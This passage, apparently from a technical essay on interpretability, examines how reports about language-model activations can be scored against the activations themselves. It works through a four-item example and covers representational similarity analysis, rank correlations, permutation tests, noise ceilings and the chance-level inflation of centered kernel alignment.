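For activations, it is easier to list natural relations, which might include distance, angle and causal influence. But a relation can be natural and still match a wrong diagram. "More than 3 apart" is as natural as "at most 3 apart", and it matched the diagram that was wrong about every pair.

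A longer list of relations also makes a chance match more likely. There are 20 ways to draw three links among four items. Suppose an evaluator can choose from ten relations, perhaps because the list includes several layers and several measures of distance, and each gives a different set of three closest pairs. A report that draws three links at random then has a 10 in 20 chance of matching one of them. If the list covers all 20 patterns, every three-link report matches and the evaluator is back in Newman's situation. The evaluator should disclose how many relations were available, not only the one that matched.

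### Prediction as a test

Smithson's own reply to Newman draws on the No Miracles Argument, which holds that a theory's success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. The standard example is Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel wrongly believed that light consists of vibrations in an ether, but his theory correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc, and its equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory. Structural realists conclude that Fresnel got the structure of light right.

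According to Smithson, someone who argues this way already believes more than Newman's trivial claim. They believe that some unobserved relations have a certain structure and that successful predictions are evidence for those relations. The relations Newman constructs have nothing to do with any prediction, so successful predictions are not evidence for them.

An evaluator can apply this reply to reports by choosing the relation using some items and then scoring the report on others. Suppose we add a fifth activation, E = (2, 0), to the example. The relation "at most 3 apart" also applies to E, which is close to all four others because the farthest, D, is 2.83 away, whereas a list of pairs drawn up for A to D doesn't cover E. Similarly, a linear map that fits 1,000 words to random points should do no better than chance on the next hundred words.

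Smithson acknowledges that the reply is only as strong as the No Miracles Argument, which has critics. Bas van Fraassen explains the success of scientific theories by selection, since scientists discard the theories that fail. Selection can also explain success here. If a researcher tries many relations on the held-out items and keeps the best, success on those items is no longer surprising, and the researcher needs to test the choice on items that were not used to make it.

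Other critics object that predictive success is weak evidence unless we know how common true theories are. Suppose one in a hundred candidate reports is accurate, accurate reports always pass the test, and inaccurate ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 accurate and 495 inaccurate ones would pass, so only about one in six of the passing reports would be accurate. We can shuffle the labels to find out how often inaccurate reports pass, but not how many of the candidates were inaccurate.

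### Relations that the system uses

Philosophers of mind faced their own version of Newman's problem and reached a different restriction. Structural theories of representation hold that internal states represent things partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such mirroring is so common that, if it were sufficient, almost anything would represent almost anything. Most defenders of these theories therefore also require the system to use the correspondence.

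An ordinary street map satisfies all four conditions of Paweł Gładziejewski's widely adopted account of structural representation. The layout of the map resembles the layout of the streets. A traveller's route depends on the map. The traveller can consult it away from the streets it shows. And if the map is wrong, the traveller can find out by getting lost.

Williams relies on a similar summary by Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder, in which a system performs a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles the things the task involves, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. The best-known candidates are place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to be active together, and in several models of navigation, rats use the connections between these cells to find short routes.

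Sceptics argue that neuroscientists have never observed a brain structure that meets Gładziejewski's conditions, whether in the firing of single neurons, in maps on the surface of the cortex or in the activity of whole populations. One of their examples is the motor homunculus, a drawing of a distorted body stretched along the motor cortex. Wilder Penfield, who introduced it, regarded it as a cartoon and memory aid and did not expect it to be accurate. If the sceptics are right, the condition of use excludes even the textbook cases.

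A report that describes only the geometry of the activations can be accurate without meeting this condition. The condition applies once someone offers the report as an account of what the model represents or how it produces its answers.

### Which relations does a language model use?

Williams divides use into two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation. In an example from Nicholas Shea, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. An activation also has many properties that don't affect later processing, such as whether the last stored digit of its first number is even. The relation "the report draws a line between them" doesn't affect later processing either, so requiring sensitivity rules out the trick that defeated the restriction to real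 relations.

The other question is whether success at a task depends on the match between internal and external relations. Distances in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the brain might even respond to its own internal distances, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

In a transformer, the attention component certainly computes one kind of relation between activations. Leaving aside some rescaling, it gives each pair of positions i and j in a text the score

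score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j),

where h_i and h_j are the activations at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are tables of numbers that the model learned in training. The score determines how much information moves from j to i. It is not a distance, since swapping i and j generally changes it, and it can ignore any direction in the activations that W_Q or W_K removes.

Experiments also provide evidence that models add and subtract particular vectors. Williams discusses experiments from 2024 in which Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models name the capital of a country. At certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its prospective answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the answer tended to change from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention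 had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it raised the capital's rank without making it the answer. Williams suggests that the model may compute the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, which would use a relation between activations, but calls this speculative. The experiments show only that adding the vector affects the model's output.

Some evidence also suggests that models use position along a direction. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only a little.

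Williams has two reservations about this experiment. First, both models had been trained only to predict text, so Williams would measure their success by how probable their answers are, not by whether they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction. Models trained further on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty can have truth as part of their task. Second, the researchers did not test the rival explanation that the models use patterns of word use that happen to resemble geography. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit each structure separately and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The two structures can differ because texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. The result would affect how a report should label the structure, even if its distances were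 correct.

The evidence is weakest for the relation that reports most often describe, distance or cosine similarity between activations from separate prompts. A model that processes "tiger" in one prompt and "lion" in another never has both activations available at once, so it cannot compare them. Distance may still matter indirectly, because later layers tend to respond similarly to nearly identical activations, but Williams leaves open whether models are sensitive to distance in general. Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku avoid this problem by using causal influence as their relation, although they trace influences in the stand-in model.

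Suppose the next layer in the four-item example reads only the horizontal coordinate. On that coordinate, C and D are identical, and B is 3 away from both. The report's one ordering mistake, placing B closer to D than to C, now concerns a difference that the layer doesn't use. But the report also rates C and D as further apart than A and B, which is correct for the full activations but wrong for the horizontal coordinate alone.

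## What does representational similarity analysis count as a faithful report?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can meet Newman's demand for a definite relation, because the researcher can choose a measure of difference before seeing any results. Using that measure, the researcher tabulates how different each pair of items is in each of two systems that have processed the same items, then correlates the two tables. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brains with other brains and with computer models. If one table comes from a model's activations and the other from the ratings in a report, the correlation is a score for the report. A high score means that the pairs, ordered from most to least alike, fall in nearly the same order in the report as in the activations.

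### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light or the taste of a fruit, but need not itself be square. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among internal states match the relations among objects, although no state has to resemble its object.

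Philosophers later argued over whether this idea could be used to compare minds. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts the dispute. Paul Churchland treated a brain's response to an object as a position in a space defined by the activity of its neurons. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same number of neurons or the same connections, so there is no common space in which to compare positions. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell avoided this problem by comparing the distances between positions within each network. They found that networks with different numbers of units, trained on the same data, arranged their inputs in similar ways.

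Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned the idea into a general method for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). To compare a computer model with a brain scan directly, researchers would have to know which unit of the model corresponds to which measurement channel. They can compare dissimilarity tables without knowing this, because the model's table and the brain's table both have one row per item, regardless of the number of units or channels. Tables are even more necessary for reports, since a similarity rating has no coordinates to pair with those of an activation.

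### Building and comparing the tables

To score a report this way, an evaluator has to:

1. Choose the items and record an activation for each, at a stated layer and in a stated context.
2. Compute a dissimilarity for every pair of activations, such as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance or 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Fill a second table from the report, with the same items in the same order.
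4. Correlate the entries above the diagonal. The tables are symmetric, so these entries include each pair once, and n items give n(n − 1)/2 of them.
5. Estimate how much noise the tables contain, and shuffle the item labels to see what scores chance would produce.

A recent example, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), compares language models' representations of image captions with brain activity and with people's similarity judgements. It uses cosine distances, Spearman's rank correlation and 1,000 shuffles, and repeats the analysis for each layer and each participant.

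Most researchers correlate ranks instead of the values themselves. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend this in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* because they see little reason to expect a linear relationship between a model's dissimilarities and a brain's. Correlating ranks also makes sense for ratings, since a rating of 8 need not mean twice the distance of a rating of 4.

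The correlation must exclude the diagonal. Every item has zero dissimilarity to itself, so the two tables share a diagonal of zeros even if they have nothing else in common. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) shows in a simulation that including these entries can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. With the four items A to D, the average score over all 24 ways of assigning the report's labels to the activations is exactly 0 without the diagonal and 0.77 with it. But the paper recommends measuring the diagonal, by comparing repeated recordings of the same item, to check how reliable a table is.

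Noise also makes distances too large. If an evaluator averages a word's activation over a sample of sentences, the average will differ from what a larger sample would give. These errors add to the expected squared distance between two words. In the four-item example, the squared distances for AB and CD are 1 and 4. If the errors in A and B each have a total variance of 2, the expected squared distance for AB becomes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the closest pair looks further apart than CD. Researchers can remove this bias by splitting the sentences into two halves and computing the difference between the two words' average activations in each half. They then take the inner product of the two differences, where independent errors cancel on average.

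### Scoring the four items

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank. If no values tie, d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and m is the number of pairs, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

The report on the four items ranks BC and BD in the wrong order and the other four pairs correctly. BC and BD are each one rank off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

The high score of 0.943 does not change if we swap C and D in the internals, although the error moves from the pairs that include B to the pairs that include A. The correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer the report's own labels to a version that confuses the two items. The next best relabellings reach only 0.771, so 2 of the 24 labellings, including the original, score 0.943, and a permutation test gives p ≈ 0.083. Even a perfect ranking could not give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042.

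A much cruder report that only sorts the items into two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}, and rates every pair as "same group" or "different group" also scores high, at 0.828. A reader who saw only this correlation might think the report had captured most of the geometry, but eight of the 24 relabellings leave the two groups unchanged, so its p-value is 1/3.

A cruder report can score higher than a more detailed one. For example, a report with only three levels might rate AB and CD near, BC and BD intermediate, and AC and AD far. This report treats C and D identically, yet it scores 0.956, higher than the original ratings, because Spearman's correlation penalizes a tie less than a wrong ordering. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τA when some reports contain ties. To compute it, we count the comparisons between pairs that both tables order the same way, subtract the number they order in opposite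 ways, and divide the difference by the total number of comparisons, which is 15 here. Ties add nothing to either count. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster alternative, ρa, which is the average Spearman correlation over random ways of breaking the ties.

| Report | Spearman | Kendall's τA | ρa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.943 |
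| Three levels | 0.956 | 0.800 | 0.914 |
| Two groups | 0.828 | 0.533 | 0.686 |

The same reversal happens with data of a realistic size. Nili and colleagues simulated brain recordings of 92 images for 12 people, so they knew the true geometry. The true model fitted best with Kendall's τA, but with Spearman's correlation, two models that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher.

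### What the score ignores

With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores any rotation of the activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives a short proof. If K is the table of inner products between activations, then

distance(a, b)² = K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b).

Rotating the activations preserves their inner products, and therefore the distances between them. Adding the same vector to all activations also preserves the distances, and multiplying all activations by the same number preserves the order of the distances. Because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, any change to the dissimilarities that preserves their order, such as squaring them, doesn't affect the score.

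Comparing only the order of the distances can hide large differences between arrangements. Four points in three dimensions could have distances of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05, in the same order as the distances in the example. The rank correlation between the two arrangements would be 1, although these four points are almost equally far apart and the longest distance in the example is more than four times the shortest. If there are many items and few dimensions, the order of the distances almost determines the arrangement. But n points can be almost equally far apart, with their distances in any order, in any space with at least n − 1 dimensions, and activation spaces have thousands.

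RSA therefore accepts a report that ranks the similarities correctly even if it doesn't identify the properties that make the items similar. Fodor and Lepore had already raised this objection against Churchland. One person might think of a dog as small and medium in speed, and another as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog would have the same position in each person's representational space, but the two people would be representing different facts about it.

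Philosophers known as holists hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same relations represent the same things by definition. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) reply that researchers usually want to know more, such as whether a visual system identifies objects by their shape or by how they reflect light. Anyone who expects a report to name the property a model responds to therefore needs evidence beyond an RSA score, even though a holist can accept the score as complete.

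Ignoring rotation is easier to defend. Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen compare it to peeling a layer off an onion, because it removes the details of which neuron carries what and leaves the information that later neurons can read. If we rotate the activations in an artificial network and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that multiply them, the network still computes the same function. Schütt and colleagues add that the full table of distances captures the information in every linear projection of the activations, provided the noise is equally strong in all directions. This supports using the full table, but a rank correlation uses only part of the information in it.

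RSA is also sensitive to changes that may make no difference to the network. If we triple the vertical coordinate of all four items, the next layer can compensate by dividing that coordinate by three. The report's score still falls from 0.943 to 0.543, because C and D are now further apart than A and C.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines the problem in deep linear networks, simplified networks that only multiply their inputs by successive tables of weights. In some of these networks, the task leaves the similarities among internal states largely undetermined. As their weights drifted in a random walk, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared computed the same function. The scores tracked function reliably only when further constraints forced each function to have a single similarity table. Even then, two kinds of constraint produced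 different tables for the same function. A report could therefore match one model's geometry well and another's poorly even though the two models behave identically.

### Distance, centring, layer and items

The four-item report gets very different scores depending on choices that a researcher could defend in good faith.

| Comparison | Spearman |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.943 |
| Cosine distance after centring | 0.657 |
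| Cosine distance after adding (1, 1) to every activation, without centring | −0.143 |
| Euclidean distance in a layer that keeps only the horizontal coordinate | 0.912 |
| Euclidean distance, items A, B and C only | 1.000 |
| Euclidean distance, items B, C and D only | 0.500 |

Moving the origin can rearrange the whole table of cosine distances. After we add (1, 1) to every activation, B and D become the closest pair because they lie in similar directions. Centring prevents this, but the centre depends on the choice of items. Adding a fifth item would therefore change the cosine distance between A and B even if neither activation changed. Dujmović and colleagues cite Fernando Ramírez's earlier finding that centring can make clearly distinct tables highly correlated and similar tables dissimilar. They also cite a comparison of many distance measures in which none did best in every study.

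Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, concludes that similar RSA results can support incompatible conclusions about the underlying neural code, and that different but plausible assumptions about noise can reverse an inference. Ramirez argues that valid comparisons require an explicit model of how the representation, the noise and the measurement together produce the data. Part of this criticism concerns brain scanners, which record neural activity indirectly. It applies less to language models because researchers can read their activations exactly. In both cases, RSA results depend on the origin and on the lengths of the activations.

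A score can also stay almost the same when the layer changes. Compared with the horizontal coordinate alone, the report is wrong about which pair is closest, but its score drops only from 0.943 to 0.912. A researcher who compares many layers and publishes the best score also needs to correct for that search.

The choice of items can matter more than any of this. The report is perfect on any three items except B, C and D. Dujmović and colleagues built a larger example with two systems, one based on the straight-line distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. The systems had very similar geometries for a set of birds and bicycles but not for one of dogs and aeroplanes, although neither system had changed. Apart from any problem with the method's arithmetic, a high score may reflect a property of the items that both systems happen to share.

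### Why six pairs are not six observations

Moving one activation changes its distance to every other item, which is three of the six distances in the four-item example and 99 of 4,950 with 100 items. The entries in a dissimilarity table are therefore not independent, and standard p-values for correlations, which assume independence, are too small. If the six pairs were independent, 6 of the 720 possible rankings would score 0.943 or higher, giving a p-value of 0.0083. Shuffling the items gave a p-value of 0.083, ten times as large.

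Shuffling items preserves these dependencies because each item's distances move with it. But the test needs enough items to be informative. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven because six items allow only 720 permutations. Their software requires at least 20 because nobody had validated the test on very small sets.

The shuffling procedure also tests only whether the two tables are unrelated. It can't show which of two reports is better, because shuffling simulates the case where neither report is related to the model's internals. To compare two reports, Schütt and colleagues use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new sample from the existing items, with replacement, rebuild the tables, and measure how much the difference between the two reports' scores varies. Some items appear more than once in a sample, so they exclude the entries that compare an item with its own copy.

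A researcher may want a result to hold for new people as well as new items. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, so Schütt and colleagues combine three estimates of the variance:

corrected variance = 2(variance from resampling people + variance from resampling items) − variance from resampling both.

The first two estimates each contain the noise once, so doubling their sum counts it four times. The third contains it three times, so subtracting it leaves the noise in once. An evaluator scoring a report on a language model could resample prompts instead of people to check that the result does not depend on a particular wording.

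### More items and noise ceilings

More items make a chance match less likely, but they do not help detect a crude report. Suppose there are 20 items in two groups of ten, and every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups. Only one in 92,378 relabellings keeps the groups intact, so the two-group report is now highly significant, whereas its p-value with four items was 1/3. Its Spearman correlation does not fall either, and approaches √3/2, or about 0.87, as the groups grow.

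Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, found the same weakness in simulations with 100 items, half of them animate. They built a detailed table of similarities in meaning from lists of the items' properties and simulated 24 brain signals, 12 of which were pure noise. When the other 12 distinguished only animate from inanimate items, they matched the detailed table at least as well as when they carried its three main components, with four signals for each. One component accounted for 81% of the variation in the table, so a signal that captured little else could still correlate strongly with it. Averaging also removed more noise when all 12 signals carried the same distinction than when only four carried each component.

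RSA can also miss structure. In the same simulations, signals that encoded only the second or third component scored poorly even with little noise. Cox and colleagues instead trained a decoder to predict where held-out items lie on each component, to find which parts of the structure a signal contains. An earlier RSA study had found that recordings from the surface of the anterior temporal lobe matched a simple animate–inanimate table and a detailed one equally well, but the decoder recovered graded differences along several dimensions from these recordings. An evaluator could also score a report one component at a time, so that a correct division into two groups would not hide errors elsewhere.

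A noise ceiling estimates how high a correct model could score given the noise in the data. Nili and colleagues compute two bounds from the tables of several people. For the upper bound, they average everyone's table and correlate the average with each person's own, which gives a slightly high estimate because each person contributed to the average. For the lower bound, they leave each person out of the average before correlating it with that person's table. If a report scores 0.5, noise may account for nearly all of the shortfall when the ceiling is between 0.5 and 0.55, but the report is missing something if the ceiling is 0.95.

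Reaching the ceiling does not show that a report is correct. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, the two categorical models that beat the true model under Spearman's correlation were also within the ceiling range. Many different reports may reach a low ceiling, which is a reason to collect better data.

### Comparing rival reports

Defenders of RSA require more than a significant correlation. Nili and colleagues call significance "a very low bar" because many models explain some part of a brain's geometry, and in their simulation even models with very small correlations were significant. They recommend testing several models against each other. A report could similarly be tested against a table based on word frequency, a two-group sorting by dictionary category, and ratings from people who have never seen the activations. A detailed report deserves credit only for what it adds to these.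 In the four-item example, the Spearman correlation for the original ratings was only 0.115 higher than for the two-group report.

Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful despite their results, provided each table represents a definite hypothesis, such as that a system treats equally bright images as similar. They object to inferring a shared mechanism from a match between two complex systems when nobody knows which features produced either table. A report that includes the reason for rating two items as similar is closer to the first case, because an evaluator can build a table from that reason and test it separately.

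*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) explains that conventional RSA tests a predefined geometry without fitting any weights. This is another advantage over methods that fit a translation between two systems, because a flexible linear map can be adjusted until the systems match. However, a fixed distance measure counts every coordinate equally, including those the next layer never uses. Some versions of RSA do fit weights to the coordinates. Schütt and colleagues score these versions only on items and people they did not use for fitting.

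Comparing overall scores can still hide the error an evaluator cares about. Shah and colleagues warn that a language model can fit human data well on average but fail on the contrast an experiment was designed to test. If an evaluator wants to know whether B's activation is closer to C's or to D's, the ratings that scored 0.943 rank the two distances in the wrong order, and the two-group report doesn't distinguish between them.

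## What does centered kernel alignment measure, and how high can it score by chance?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two systems using the inner products between items, whereas RSA usually uses distances. The inner product of two activations is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is large when both activations are long and point in similar directions. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare the layers of neural networks, but the second system can also be a set of vectors computed from a report. Scores range from 0 to 1, but two unrelated sets of vectors can score above 0.9 when there are many more coordinates than items.

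### The formula

Suppose a researcher records the activations for n items in a table X, with one row per item and one column for each of the dx coordinates. A second table, Y, has the same items in the same order and dy columns. After subtracting each column's average from that column, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

YᵀX has one entry for each pair of columns, one from Y and one from X. Each entry is the sum of the two columns' item-by-item products, so it is far from zero if the columns rise and fall together across the items. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Because the entries are squared, columns that move in opposite directions also count as related. XᵀX and YᵀY contain the same kind of sums for pairs of columns within each system, and dividing by their norms gives two identical systems a score of 1.

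The numerator can also be computed from items instead of coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use the identity

‖YᵀX‖² = sum over all i and j of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the centred vectors for item i. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of inner products, each treated as one long vector. The four-item example has this table for its activations:

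| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.31 | 3.06 | −3.69 | −4.69 |
| B | 3.06 | 1.81 | −1.94 | −2.94 |
| C | −3.69 | −1.94 | 3.31 | 2.31 |
| D | −4.69 | −2.94 | 2.31 | 5.31 |

A and B have a positive inner product because they lie on the same side of the average. A and D have the most negative inner product because they lie far from the average on opposite sides. Each diagonal entry is an item's squared distance from the average.

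A kernel is any function that gives the similarity of two items and behaves like an inner product. Linear CKA uses the inner product itself. With the main alternative, the RBF kernel, similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two items move apart, at a rate set by a bandwidth parameter. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

CKA does not change if we rotate or reflect either system, shift all its items together, or multiply all its coordinates by the same number. Like RSA, it changes if we stretch some directions more than others. For example, tripling the vertical coordinate of the four items lowers their CKA with the original activations from 1 to 0.78.

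CKA uses the sizes of the inner products and includes the diagonal, whereas the usual form of RSA compares only ranks and omits the diagonal. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is nonetheless equivalent, under certain conditions, to a whitened form of RSA, which accounts for the dependence between distances that share an item.

### Why Kornblith and colleagues proposed it

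In 2019 many researchers compared networks by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each system's coordinates that correlate most strongly. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either system doesn't change the CCA score, even if it stretches some directions more than others. This seems reasonable, because a network can compensate for any such transformation in the next layer's weights.

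Kornblith and colleagues proved that this tolerance makes the comparison meaningless when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are items. A linear map can then turn one such layer into any other, provided that neither has redundant items, so a measure that ignores these maps must give both layers the same score. With 50 words and activations of 4,096 numbers, CCA would give the same score to an accurate set of vectors and a random set of the same width.

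They also argued that the lengths of different directions carry information. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. CKA gives these directions the most weight. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variation along the principal components of the two systems, and uᵢ and vⱼ are the items' normalized positions along them, then

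‖YᵀX‖² = sum over all i and j of λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

To test the measures, they trained ten image-recognition networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights. They then checked how often a layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
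| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA's numerator without the division | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, narrow bandwidth | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, wide bandwidth | 99.3% |

The advantage was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. The test also shows only that CKA can be used to pick the best match from a list of layers. Someone scoring one report against one layer would want to know what a score of, say, 0.8 means, and the test doesn't show that.

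### Turning a report into vectors or a kernel

CKA requires either a vector for each item or a table of inner products, and few reports contain either. When a report is written in prose, the text embedding of each item's description can serve as its row of Y, although the embedding model may place two descriptions close together because they are similar in style or length.

Ratings of how different the items are can be converted without another model. If we treat each rating as a distance, the corresponding inner product is

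½(row average i + row average j − overall average − rating²),

where the averages are of the squared ratings, including the zeros on the diagonal. For the four-item report this gives 11.06 for A and B and −21.19 for A and D, and a CKA with the activations of 0.964. The result is not quite legitimate. Kornblith and colleagues allow any valid kernel, but these ratings violate the triangle inequality, so no set of points could produce them. With an invalid kernel, even the guarantee that the score lies between 0 and 1 no longer holds.

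A diagram can supply distances too, such as the number of links between two nodes. Less informative reports convert just as easily.

| Report on the four items | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.964 |
| Original ratings with C and D swapped | 0.956 |
| Each item's horizontal position only | 0.979 |
| Chain diagram A–B–C–D, counting links | 0.932 |
| Two groups, {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.946 |
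| Same rating for every pair | 0.649 |

The report that omits the vertical coordinate scores higher than the one with a rating for every pair, because most of the variation among the four activations is horizontal. Dividing the items into two groups lowers the score by only 0.018 relative to the full ratings, compared with 0.115 under Spearman's correlation. Even a report with the same rating for every pair scores 0.649, although it contains no information about which items are alike.

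Small errors also lower CKA very little. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how much a system prompt changes a language model's activations, derives a bound on how far a small disturbance can lower the score. The bound grows with the square of the disturbance, so halving an already small disturbance divides the maximum drop by about four. Errors that a reader would care about may therefore be present even when the score is 0.99.

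### The chance level for random data

To see how high unrelated data can score, suppose that every number in X and Y is an independent random draw from the same normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in all directions. We can work out the typical size of each part of the formula:

1. Each entry of YᵀX averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. There are dx·dy entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² averages (n − 1)·dx·dy.
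2. In XᵀX, the dx diagonal entries are each about n − 1, and the squares of the other dx(dx − 1) entries average n − 1. Together they give ‖XᵀX‖² an average of (n − 1)·dx·(n + dx).
3. The same reasoning gives ‖YᵀY‖² an average of (n − 1)·dy·(n + dy).

Dividing the first result by the square roots of the other two gives

chance level ≈ √( dx·dy / ((n + dx)(n + dy)) ).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give almost the same formula, which comes from earlier work on biological data and has n + 1 in place of n. For activations of 4,096 numbers and text embeddings of 1,024, the chance level depends on the number of items as follows:

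| Items | Chance level |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

With 50 items, random numbers score about 0.97, so a good report can only score between 0.97 and 1 if it is to be distinguished from them. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so both tables of inner products have large, similar numbers on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere. The diagonal holds each item's inner product with itself, so the tables resemble each other no matter which description goes with which activation. RSA avoids this problem by leaving out the diagonal.

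The inflation persists even when the two systems are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two systems that share part of their signal and would score only 0.25 with unlimited items. If the number of items stays fixed while the vectors get wider, the score approaches 1.

### Why real data score lower

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The participation ratio is one measure of how many directions they effectively use. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. The ratio is 10 for data that vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, and it is close to 1 when one direction dominates. For the four activations, it is 1.27.

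The participation ratio also gives an exact chance level for any data set. If we shuffle which row of Y goes with which row of X and average CKA over all possible shuffles, the result is

average shuffled CKA = √(PR of X × PR of Y) / (n − 1),

where both participation ratios come from the n items themselves. Fifty isotropic activations of 4,096 numbers have a participation ratio of about 48 and the matching embeddings one of about 47, which gives 0.97 again. If the ratios were 12 and 8, the chance level would be only 0.20. For the four items and the original ratings, it is 0.38.

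*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites repeated findings that networks effectively use far fewer dimensions than their layers have coordinates. A score of 0.97 from 50 real activations is therefore unlikely to be pure chance. But evaluators have to compute the chance level for their own data, because no fixed score separates related from unrelated systems.

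Irrelevant variation can also hide a real match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding many coordinates of strong random noise to one of two identical representations lowers their score to at most roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and n is the number of items. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 items, that is 0.1. An accurate report could also score low if its text embedding mostly reflected differences in wording.

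Using more items lowers the chance level and makes the score more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that CKA scores for pairs of vision models settled at about 10,000 images for most versions of CKA and about 30,000 for an RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth, but few reports describe that many items.

### Debiased estimators

Because the diagonal causes the inflation, statisticians remove it. The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal of each table to zero and replaces every other entry aᵢⱼ with

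aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j, and t is the sum of the whole table. After this adjustment each row adds up to zero without its diagonal entry. The score is again the cosine similarity of the two tables, but now it averages exactly 0 over all shuffles and can range from −1 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this correction in an updated version of their paper. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also sets the diagonals to zero, in a method that computes CKA from small batches of items because the activations of a large network for a whole data set may not fit in memory.

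To test how much the correction matters, Murphy and colleagues compared a table of random numbers, with 1,024 items and 1,024 columns, with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The formula gives a chance level of 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. The chance level approaches 1 only when both tables have many more columns than items.

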